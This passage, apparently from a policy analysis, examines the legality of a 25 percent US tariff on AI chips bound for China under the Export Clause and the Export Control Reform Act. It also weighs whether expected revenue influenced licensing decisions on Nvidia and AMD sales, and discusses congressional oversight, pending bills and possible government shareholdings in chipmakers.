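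Giving the regulator a complete veto would have been risky in Groningen, because a regulator concerned only with earthquakes might have cut off gas that people needed for heating. A more workable rule would let the regulator set the safe level of extraction and allow the minister to exceed it only for a stated need that a court could check, such as heating in a cold winter. Under this rule, Kamp could have defended some of the 54 billion cubic metres but would have had to show why homes needed the rest.

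Independent funding protects a regulator from a minister who wants it to be less assertive, but the source of the money matters. The American commission proposed that the oil industry pay for its own regulation through fees, which covered about 3 percent of the offshore agency's budget in 2011. A fee on each well or rig would give the safety regulator a financial stake in drilling. Congress could avoid this by setting the budget first and dividing the cost among the companies, so that the regulator received the same amount however many wells they drilled.

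Courts protect safety less dependably than the Dutch case suggests, because opponents of safety rules can sue too. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a federal judge in New Orleans overturned the government's six-month halt to deep-water drilling. The same court threw out a safety directive because the government had skipped the required public comment, and later ordered the regulator to act on delayed drilling applications. The Council of State could protect the people of Groningen because residents and municipalities had the right to challenge an extraction plan and did so.

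## Whether the law restrains a charge on chip exports

Residents of Groningen went to court and forced the Dutch government to extract less gas, but no American court appears to have ruled on the 25 percent charge on chips bound for China. Two laws seem to prohibit the charge. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering an export licence application. The US government collects the charge at customs as an import duty and argues in effect that neither ban applies.

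### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's *Export Clause* reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause was one of the compromises that made the Constitution possible. Southern states feared that a Congress led by the North would tax their exports. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), the leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the framers responded by "completely denying to Congress the power to tax exports at all".

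IBM shipped American-made products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign companies. A federal tax applied to premiums paid to foreign insurers, whether or not the insured goods were exports. IBM paid the tax for 1975 to 1984 and sued for a refund. The government admitted that a 1915 precedent was against it, but argued that the Export Clause should allow any tax that treats exports no worse than other goods. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, holding that Congress may not tax goods on their way out of the country, even through a general tax.

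Exporters pay the same taxes as everyone else on goods that have not started their journey abroad, but even then a tax may not single out exports. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said that the Export Clause prohibits duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation".

| Case | Charge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | 25 cents for a stamp marking a package of tobacco for export | Allowed |
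| *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) | Stamp tax on shipping documents for exports | Forbidden |
| *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) | General tax on a type of cheese, made under contract for export | Allowed |
| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | Income tax on an exporter's profits | Allowed |
| *Spalding v. Edwards* (1923) | General tax on baseball equipment, sold as it reached the export carrier | Forbidden |
| *IBM* (1996) | General tax on foreign insurance, applied to export shipments | Forbidden |

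### When a charge counts as a fee

The government may still charge exporters for a service. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to tell such a fee from a tax in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). A shoe company had paid the Harbor Maintenance Tax on goods it exported in 1994. The tax was 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government called it a user fee because the money went towards maintaining harbours.

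The Court unanimously rejected that description. A ship's cost to a port depends on its size, how long it stays and whether it needs a dredged channel, and the value of its cargo does not reliably indicate any of these. A valid fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. The tobacco stamps of 1876 met this standard because each cost the same however much tobacco the package held, and the price was reasonable for a system that prevented fraud.

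Congress had called the harbour charge a tax in the law that created it, but the Court did not rely on the label. Quoting the tobacco case, it said judges "must regard things rather than names". The ruling cost the federal budget about $250 million a year, according to Government Executive (1998). By early November 2026, the chip tariff had produced nearly four times that amount in assessed duties.

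A 25 percent charge on chips could not count as a fee. Reviewing a licence application probably costs the government about the same whether the chips are worth $1 million or $30 million, but the charge would be $250,000 on the first and $7.5 million on the second. An independent laboratory, not the government, does the testing.

### The ban on licence fees

Even a fee that only matched the cost of reviewing an application would be illegal. Under the Export Control Reform Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

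Together, the two bans leave little room for a charge on exports. A payment that covers the cost of reviewing an export is a licence fee, which the act forbids, and a payment that covers no particular service is a tax, which the Constitution forbids on exports. The administration never found a legal way to collect the 15 percent it wanted from sales of the H20. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, cited both laws when he refused to pay.

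The fee ban mentions only the handling of an application, so a defender of the 15 percent charge could have argued that the ban does not cover a payment due after a sale. One official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Export Compliance Daily in August 2025 that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. Thea Kendler, the former head of export licensing, still thought the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". The president had made this argument harder to defend by saying that he wanted the money in return for releasing Nvidia from the restriction.

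The 25 percent tariff avoids the fee ban more easily because it applies to any covered chip that enters the country without an exemption, whatever BIS decides about a licence. An importer whose licence application failed would apparently still owe the duty.

### An import duty or an export tax

The government's best argument is that a duty on goods entering the country is a duty on imports, which the Constitution allows. Section 232 lets the president act against imports that threaten national security, and the courts have read it broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil, rejecting the challengers' argument that the law allowed only limits on quantity.

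The tariff is also part of a larger proposed plan. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), an analysis by the trade-law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes two phases that the Commerce Department recommended. The narrow tariff on a few advanced chips would come first, while trade talks continued. Broader tariffs would follow, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The government could say that it charges only for chips that do not help build an American industry.

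The duty is not formally limited to exports either. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, the exemption for data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company that put H200s in a smaller data centre might therefore owe the duty on chips that never left the country, unless it qualified for another exemption.

The timing of the duty also helps the government, because customs charges it when the chips arrive, before anyone exports them. Cornell v. Coyne, the 1904 cheese case, allows ordinary taxes at that stage.

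Critics reply that the tax is unlawful. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Finance, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal accuse the administration of trying "to mask an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff action". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said, "They were trying to do something illegal" (quoted in Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

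The structure of the tariff supports these accusations, though they come from political opponents. Section 232 lets the president adjust imports so that they "will not threaten to impair the national security". The threat the Commerce Department identified was American dependence on foreign chips. A chip that spends a few days in an American laboratory before leaving for China adds nothing to that dependence, but the tariff applies to it and exempts most of the chips that Americans will depend on.

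The licence rule further weakens the import-duty argument because it gives Nvidia a reason to bring the chips to the United States. A government that wanted to reduce imports of these chips would not create that incentive.

The critics can therefore argue under the Export Clause that customs charges the chips because of their "intended exportation", in the words of the 1886 case, since the same chips would usually be exempt if they stayed in the United States. They can also argue that the trip from Taiwan to China is a single export shipment with a short stop. If the Chinese buyer has already ordered the chips when they land, they are arguably in export transit from the start, and even a general tax on goods in export transit is forbidden.

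That second argument is riskier. The clause protects goods "exported from any State", and the government could answer that a chip passing from Taiwan to China is not exported from a state. But the tariff applies to goods entering "for consumption" in the United States. It would be awkward for the government to collect that duty and then argue, for the purpose of the Constitution, that the chips had only passed through the country.

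### What the refusal of drawback shows

The proclamation does not allow drawback, so the import duty works in practice as a charge on exports. Critics can reasonably cite the lack of drawback as a sign of the tariff's purpose.

Denying drawback, the refund of import duty on goods that are later exported, is on its own weaker evidence of an intent to tax exports than it seems. Congress created drawback by statute, and the Constitution does not require it. President Trump's 2018 Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium also denied drawback, but they were not designed to tax exports and fell mainly on metal that stayed in the United States.

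In *Nufarm America's Inc. v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court also upheld a duty on goods that a company had imported and then exported. The Heritage Foundation's *Export Taxation Clause* lists the case among the main decisions on the clause. Nufarm had imported chemicals duty-free on condition that it exported them. When it sent the finished goods to Canada, customs charged duty because the North American trade agreement limited relief on such trade. The court treated the charge as a duty on the original import.

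The government would surely rely on the Nufarm case, but it differs in two important ways. Nufarm brought its chemicals to the United States for its own business reasons, while the chips enter because of the licence rule. The duty on Nufarm's chemicals also normally applied to imports that stayed in the country, most of which the chip tariff exempts. Combined with these differences, the refusal of drawback weakens the government's position. The critics have the better argument if judges look at how the charge works, as they did in the shoe company's case, but the government has the better argument if they look only at the moment when customs collects the money.

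The reason for a ruling would matter as much as the result, because Congress could repair some defects and not others.

| If a court found that the charge was | Who could make it lawful |
|---|---|
| A fee for a licence | Congress, by repealing the fee ban |
| An import duty that Section 232 does not allow | Congress, by authorising the duty |
| A tax on exports | Nobody, short of amending the Constitution |

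### Why the question may never reach a court

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have *standing*, which requires showing that the measure has caused them a particular harm and that a ruling could remedy it. A company that pays a tax almost always has standing to challenge it. IBM and U.S. Shoe sued for refunds, and some 4,000 other cases against the harbour tax were pending in the trade court when the Supreme Court ruled on it.

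Unlike those exporters, who had little to lose by suing, Nvidia has a good deal to lose, because the government it would be suing also decides whether it may sell to China. A refund on its sales in the quarter to October would be worth about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. But BIS could respond to a suit by restoring the presumption of denial, and Nvidia would then keep its refund but lose permission for later sales.

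Nvidia could resist the 15 percent without going to court by refusing to pay, but it cannot do that with a customs duty. The company stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, so it has less to lose from a dispute over that chip, but it still wants permission to sell newer ones.

Peter Harrell, the former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would not challenge the 15 percent fee because they had "agreed" to it, but that other exporters would sue if such fees became common. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security thought there was "a very good chance all of this gets struck down in the courts". TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* reported similar expectations. No lawsuit against the chip tariff seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

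Anyone else who wanted to sue would face an obstacle:

| Possible challenger | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| An American company that pays the duty on chips it keeps | It can attack the use of Section 232, but it has no exports for the Export Clause to protect |
| A Chinese buyer | It pays only through a higher price, and it needs the licence as much as Nvidia does |
| A state government | Chips for the public sector are exempt |
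| A member of Congress | Courts rarely let individual legislators sue over a president's misuse of a law |
| A taxpayer or worried citizen | The harm is one that everybody shares |

The Export Control Reform Act also exempts licensing decisions from the general law that people use to sue federal agencies. A critic therefore cannot easily challenge the licences instead of the tariff.

States and businesses have challenged other tariffs in court. In August 2026, California, Arizona and 23 other states sued over tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, according to Law360's *25 States Sue Trump Over 3rd Round Of Global Tariffs*. Two businesses have been fighting a different set of tariffs before a federal appeals court, as Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports. Importers who pay those duties get no valuable permission in return, so they have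 a strong reason to sue.

The president also lost a much larger tariff case in the Supreme Court in 2026, but that ruling does not settle this dispute. According to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*, the Court held that the emergency-powers law behind many of his tariffs could not authorise tariffs on its own. The chip tariff rests instead on Section 232, under which the Court had already allowed charges in *Algonquin*. The emergency tariffs also did not raise the issue of whether an import duty was really a tax on exports. The ruling does show that the Court will strike down tariffs that matter a great deal to a president.

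### Checks inside the government

Without a lawsuit, any restraint has to come from Congress or from departments other than Commerce. The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to rely on the secretaries of Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, as well as the Commerce Department. BIS must decide licence applications with the participation of "appropriate Federal agencies". None of these other departments collects the tariff, so they have no obvious budgetary reason to approve a sale.

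But the act lets the president decide which agencies are appropriate. Congress added that licensing should follow the review procedure in a 1995 executive order, but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. Every department head also answers to the president, who announced the H200 sales and the 25 percent charge together. An official who objected to the sales would have been opposing a decision the president had already announced.

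The act requires BIS to deny a licence if the sale would significantly harm the American defence industrial base, for example by reducing the supply of something the military is likely to need. Apart from the fee ban, the licensing section does not mention revenue. Spectrum law forbids the Federal Communications Commission from basing certain decisions on expected revenue. BIS's licensing rules contain no such ban, so an official who considered the tariff's proceeds would not obviously break them.

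### What Congress can find out

Licence applications are normally confidential. The act gives congressional committees access to them but restricts what the committees may pass on. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the act to publish information on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China.

The documents showed requests to sell 3.4 million chips, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. It attributes the release to the chairman's authority and does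 not mention a committee vote.

This kind of publication can embarrass an agency and lets outsiders check who the customers are. But it comes after the approvals and depends on a chairman willing to expose an administration of his own party. It also covers only half of the conflict, because the announcement contains no figure for what the government collected.

Regular reports to Congress also don't have to include the amount of duty paid. Congress amended the act in August 2025 to require reports to two committees on licence applications involving foreign parties on certain BIS lists. According to the U.S. Code's *Licensing*, each entry must give the applicant, the product, the buyer, an estimate of the value and BIS's decision. The reports must also describe any checks on how buyers used the goods. A legislator who wanted to compare approvals with revenue would have to get the revenue figures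 from customs or the Treasury.

Congress can also question people, though the White House has taken an interest in what they disclose. According to Gooding, Teter testified that the White House had sent his lawyers a letter with an instruction about executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential. He had not read the letter and said it had not restricted his answers. Wyden and Neal have asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records, but they belong to the minority party and cannot issue subpoenas on their own. In their letter, they reminded the department that destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime.

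### The bills before Congress

The most important pending bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its champion, Republican Senator Jim Banks, had it added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, while the Senate's version had come out of committee. The two chambers then had to agree on one text.

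*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the defence package. He was the last lawmaker to do so, after leaders in both chambers had agreed.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
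| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department make companies track where advanced AI chips go after export, or monitor stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls |

None of them was law on 5 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three have a good chance of becoming law as part of it, but provisions can still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and was "now" saying it supported the bill.

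When House chairmen Mast and John Moolenaar released the transcript of Huang's testimony on 4 December, they said that Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end of the year", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills would bar the 25 percent charge or reserve its proceeds for a particular purpose. House Democrats introduced a separate bill in 2025 to ban export licence fees, but it might not cover a charge that the government collects as an import duty. A more direct remedy would be to require customs to refund the duty when the chips leave the country, which would end the charge without changing who gets a licence.

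The AI OVERWATCH Act would still limit the government's fiscal stake indirectly. While its ban lasted, no president could license Blackwell sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, which would remove the largest sum on offer. The 30-day window would also give legislators, who did not negotiate the charge, a chance to block sales of the H200 and similar chips. That may be hard to do. Congress has a comparable window for foreign arms sales, but it must pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never stopped a sale that way. If the chip window works similarly, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block a licence that the president wanted to grant.

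## Whether money has moved decisions on chip exports

The law leaves officials largely free to consider the money when they decide on chip exports, but that does not show that they did. If revenue shaped their decisions, one would expect them to have loosened limits when a company agreed to pay, gone easier on the company that paid, and resisted new limits on the trade once duties were arriving. One would also expect some of them to have given the money as a reason. Some of this happened, but much of it would probably also have happened if officials were responding instead to trade talks with China or to Nvidia's lobbying.

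### Permission and price in one announcement

The H200 decision fits the revenue explanation best. President Trump met Huang at the White House on 3 December 2025, and five days later he announced the sales and the 25 percent charge together. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter testified that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from these sales.

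The permission and the price would also have come at the same time if the president had decided to allow the sales for another reason and then asked what he could get for them. Teter called Huang Nvidia's "ultimate policymaker" and said Huang decided that December to seek the licences. By Teter's account, Nvidia began the process, not an official looking for revenue.

The H20 decision is more informative because the government permitted the sales in July 2025, before it set a price in August. Nvidia refused to pay, and the government let the sales continue. A November letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the permission to a trade deal with China.

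That is close to a fair test of the revenue explanation. The expected money did not arrive, the chip remained as dangerous as before, and officials did not tighten the limit. The test is imperfect because officials may still have hoped to find a legal way to collect, and five months later they found one for the H200.

### The chips that BIS approved

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records covering exports from December 2025 through May 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). By 11 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). According to Cameron, nearly 580,000 of the approved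 chips were Nvidia H200s. The rest were AMD MI325Xs, which are in roughly the same class.

A rough estimate of the revenue at stake in these decisions assumes that every chip sold for $27,000, the price reported for the H200 in late 2025, and that customs charged 25 percent of that.

| | Chips | Duty if the companies had shipped them all |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | $23.0 billion |
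| Approved | 879,868 | $5.9 billion |
| Approved for Tencent | 150,000 | $1.0 billion |
| Approved for Alibaba | 75,000 | $506 million |
| Approved for Baidu | 43,000 | $290 million |
| Approved for BYD | 4,000 | $27 million |

BIS therefore passed up as much as $17 billion in duty, which an agency that wanted revenue above all would be unlikely to do. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved about one chip in four and said it did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

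However, the low approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia had only about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, so the approvals covered most of what it could have delivered quickly. Approving three times as many would have raised little more money that year unless Nvidia made more H200s, which were already an old chip. Companies may also ask for larger licences than they expect to use. And the January rule capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States, whatever officials thought of the revenue.

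The choice of buyers is stronger evidence about the quality of the review. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received 31 percent of the approved chips, are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS did not ignore the list in every case.

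Inquisitr also reports that the committee found the risk of diversion (a chip ending up with someone other than the approved buyer) was rated "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application. Because the rating was always the same, it could not help reviewers tell safe buyers from risky ones. Nvidia's applications named two firms that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts", though he did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions and that the January rule added significant security requirements.

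Critics of the charge would predict a weak review, but the president had already announced the sales, which is an obvious alternative cause. A reviewer who knew of the announcement would have been reluctant to refuse well-known buyers even without the tariff, and BIS receives none of the duty.

Officials approved the shipments before much money had arrived. As of 11 May the records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped". On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" had taken place and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Dependence on the revenue therefore could not have influenced the approvals, though the hope of it could have. Even the hoped-for $5.9 billion was only about 0.12 percent of federal tax revenue.

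Kessler's description soon went out of date. At $27,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be about 89,000 chips, or 15 percent of the number BIS had approved for the company. The published records end in May, so outsiders cannot compare BIS's approval rate before and after the government began receiving the duties. That comparison would be better evidence than anything now public, and Congress could ask BIS for the later applications.

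### What officials said about the money

Teter's testimony that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury is the clearest sign that officials were thinking about revenue. *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), a commentary by a former adviser to the House Oversight Committee, describes this as the stated rationale for the H200 fee. But it could explain the fee without explaining the decision to allow the sales, because a president who had already decided to allow them would also want more money from them.

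Huang's testimony is more ambiguous. Cameron reports that Huang told lawmakers the president saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". That could refer to the 25 percent. But Huang also spoke of an opportunity for American industry "to compete in China", which he called "a big gift for us", and he may have meant that opportunity in the first remark too.

Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang's testimony demonstrated how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale", but Huang described only bargaining over a rate. Meeks's conclusion would require evidence that an official argued for letting a doubtful sale go ahead because of the duty it would bring. Nothing reported from Huang's or Teter's interview shows this.

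### Licence terms and the Megaspeed investigation

Officials can also favour a paying company by demanding less of it. Bardella writes that Kessler sent Nvidia roughly ten pages of licence terms, which Teter rejected as unworkable. Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. At $27,000 a chip, a buyer could have bought about 37,000 H200s without reaching that threshold. Teter could not recall the final figure, but said more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

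He also could not recall whether the licences required inspections after delivery, according to Evans. Looser terms make sales more likely, which raises the duty the government can expect to collect. They also please the seller, and we can't tell from this testimony whether the motive was to raise revenue or to please the seller.

The most serious allegation about enforcement concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024, according to the senators' letter, and American investigators are examining whether it diverted restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that a Commerce Department inquiry "came to a sudden halt", as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

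Most of that account comes from unnamed officials, as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes. The officials said that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Kessler, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June, and the Justice Department then took the lead on the criminal side. By this account, the case continued after the handover, though no charges have been made public.

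Teter said under oath that he spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer at the direction of Huang and two other executives, and then called Kessler. He also said he ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed in October 2025, after an Nvidia team could not complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia. The two departments date the block to June, which Teter could not recall.

Huang has acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. When lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, he answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Doing her a favour would be a private motive, unrelated to public revenue.

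President Trump has defended Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 and returned later that month. Trump told CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had found bad judgment in "somewhat unrelated incidents" but no wrongdoing, according to a transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He said he wanted Huang back because "we have to protect our geniuses", and he did not mention the duties.

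Even if officials halted the investigation to help Nvidia, that would be poor evidence that government revenue influenced them. The tariff did not exist in August 2025, and it applies only to chips that enter the United States, so the Treasury would have earned nothing from Megaspeed's purchases for its data centres in Asia. Any chips that reached China through Megaspeed would also have competed with the H200s on which the government later charged duty.

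Money could have mattered indirectly. In August 2025 the administration still expected Nvidia to pay 15 percent on the H20, so officials may have wanted to stay on good terms with the company. No published evidence supports this, and it fits badly with the behaviour of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. His department receives the duty, yet he publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed.

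The government's overall enforcement record does not suggest leniency towards smugglers. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. But the two departments chose those numbers to defend themselves, and a government that only wanted to protect its income from duties would also prosecute smugglers. Strict enforcement against a company that pays the duties, however, would count against the revenue explanation.

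### The limits of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's computing power in third countries, which had given them access to chips they could not legally buy. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This seems to contradict the idea that the government protects chip sales for the money, since the Treasury asked for the limit.

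But the rule cost the Treasury no duty, because the chips in those data centres had never passed through American customs on their way to China, and the newest ones are too fast for the tariff to cover. The government added no restrictions to the trade that does pay duty. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no further limits on older chips were needed.

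The revenue explanation predicts that pattern, but so does the security rationale, since newer chips are more useful to a rival. Bessent's earlier statements suggest that the money did not determine his view. In August 2025, before the government had collected any money, he said that the H20 raised no security concerns. There was also little revenue to protect when he spoke in November 2026, because Nvidia had said three days earlier that it would stop shipping H200s to China.

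The rule probably cost Nvidia more than it cost the government. Customers in China and Hong Kong supplied about 9.5 percent of the company's revenue that quarter, or $11 billion. Licensed chips for China made up only $2.4 billion of that. Some of the difference may have come from chips that Chinese companies used abroad. Nvidia had already begun to limit that business itself. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

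Officials have not yet had to choose between imposing a security limit and collecting a lot of duty. A proposal to ban H200 sales in a quarter when Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth would be a much better test than the remote-access rule was.

### Explanations other than revenue

Lutnick's remark about the H20 suggests that trade talks with China explain some of the loosening. Bardella writes that Teter also connected a trade negotiation with a Chinese antitrust inquiry into Nvidia that had gone quiet. If so, the chips were part of a larger exchange in which 25 percent of their price was a minor item. But wanting to please Beijing does not explain the remote-access rule, which BIS issued within days of the president's visit to Asia.

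Nvidia's lobbying is at least as plausible a cause, since the H200 announcement came so soon after Huang's visit. The company also gave $25 million to the Trust for the Mall, a charity for the National Mall in Washington. Teter said he had learned of the gift from Nvidia's government affairs team and did not know whether the White House had asked for it. Bardella asks whether the gift was connected to licensing decisions but offers no evidence that it was. If the gift did buy a licence, that would be closer to bribery than to a fiscal stake, because the Treasury received none of the money.

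Some officials also share Huang's belief that selling older American chips slows the growth of Chinese chipmakers. The president seems to see little danger in the older chips. In a Chinese version of his CNBC interview, 凤凰网's *特朗普：若黄仁勋在美国遭不公，他完全可以去中国* (2026), he calls them half obsolete and says that Blackwell and other advanced chips may not leave the country. Someone with these beliefs would allow H200 sales without any payment, but would have little reason to add a 25 percent charge, which helps Huawei, or to approve only a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to sell.

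| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The demand for 25 percent | The H20 sales that continued without payment |
| Trade talks with China | The reopening of the H20 trade | The remote-access rule |
| Nvidia's lobbying | The H200 decision, soon after Huang's visit | The charge, which Nvidia wanted lower |
| Slowing Chinese chipmakers | The sale of older chips | The charge, and the low approval rate |

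Officials may have had several motives at once. Lobbying, trade talks and a belief that the danger was small probably led the president to permit the sales, and the prospect of revenue probably led him to attach a price. The price may have helped him defend the decision in public. There is no good evidence that the price increased the number of chips BIS approved or changed who could buy them.

### A charge on Blackwell chips

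The government's stake would grow considerably if it extended the charge to faster chips. Huang has already said Nvidia would accept the same rate on Blackwell. The administration would have to change the BIS licence rule, which still presumes denial for such chips, and widen the performance ranges in the tariff proclamation. It could do both without Congress, unless the bill that would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months becomes law first.

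A large duty would also change how Congress weighs later restrictions, because the Congressional Budget Office counts lost revenue as a cost of a bill. Suppose the office expected Blackwell duties to raise $25 billion a year, a quarter of the market that Huang says Nvidia has left behind. A bill to ban the sales would then appear to add $250 billion to deficits over ten years, and its sponsors would have to find that money elsewhere or explain why they had not. With Nvidia's H200 shipments halted, a ban on those chips would cost almost nothing by the same accounting. Legislators will therefore find it much easier to restrict the trade before the revenue enters the budget forecast.

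### Government shares in chipmakers

Shares could give the government a broader interest in chip sales than any tariff. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during President Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). One is the American chipmaker Intel, which in August 2025 gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares, plus warrants to buy more at a set price.

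Intel's directors apparently felt they had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes papers prepared for Intel's board and revealed in a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider how the administration could help Intel, "including with customers". The government had leverage because Intel was due to receive federal grants for building factories. The papers give Intel's side of the discussions, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed.

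BIS is part of the Commerce Department, so the department that pressed Intel for shares also decides which chips American companies may export. That makes a promise of help with customers worrying, because an export licence is one of the most valuable kinds of help the department can give a company that wants to sell to China.

White House officials said the president's talk of a similar stake in Nvidia "should be taken seriously". Nvidia receives no comparable grants, but Primack argues that the president has other leverage because he pressed its board to bring Huang back.

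A stake in Nvidia would give the government an interest in all of the company's business, not only in the chips that pass through American customs. Shareholders gain from every profitable sale, including sales to data centres in Malaysia or Singapore that serve Chinese customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 cost the Treasury no duty, but it would have reduced the value of a government shareholding if it had lowered Nvidia's expected profits. A fine for breaking export controls could also reduce that value.

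Share prices also respond to expected profits, long before any chips are sold. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent on the day the House committee published the licence records. For each trillion dollars of Nvidia's market value, a 9.9 percent government stake would have lost about $3.3 billion that day. The Nasdaq index also fell 2.2 percent, but even the extra 1.1 points would have cost the government about $1.1 billion per trillion, more than customs had assessed on all the chips covered by the tariff by early November. These are paper losses, and the Treasury would lose cash only if it sold the shares or received smaller dividends.

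A president may still care about gains and losses on paper. He can claim credit for announcing a charge only once, but he can claim credit for a shareholding whenever its value rises. Primack notes that the president regularly boasts about how much Intel's shares have gained since the government acquired its stake. If the government owned part of Nvidia, each new export restriction could reduce a gain he would like to quote.
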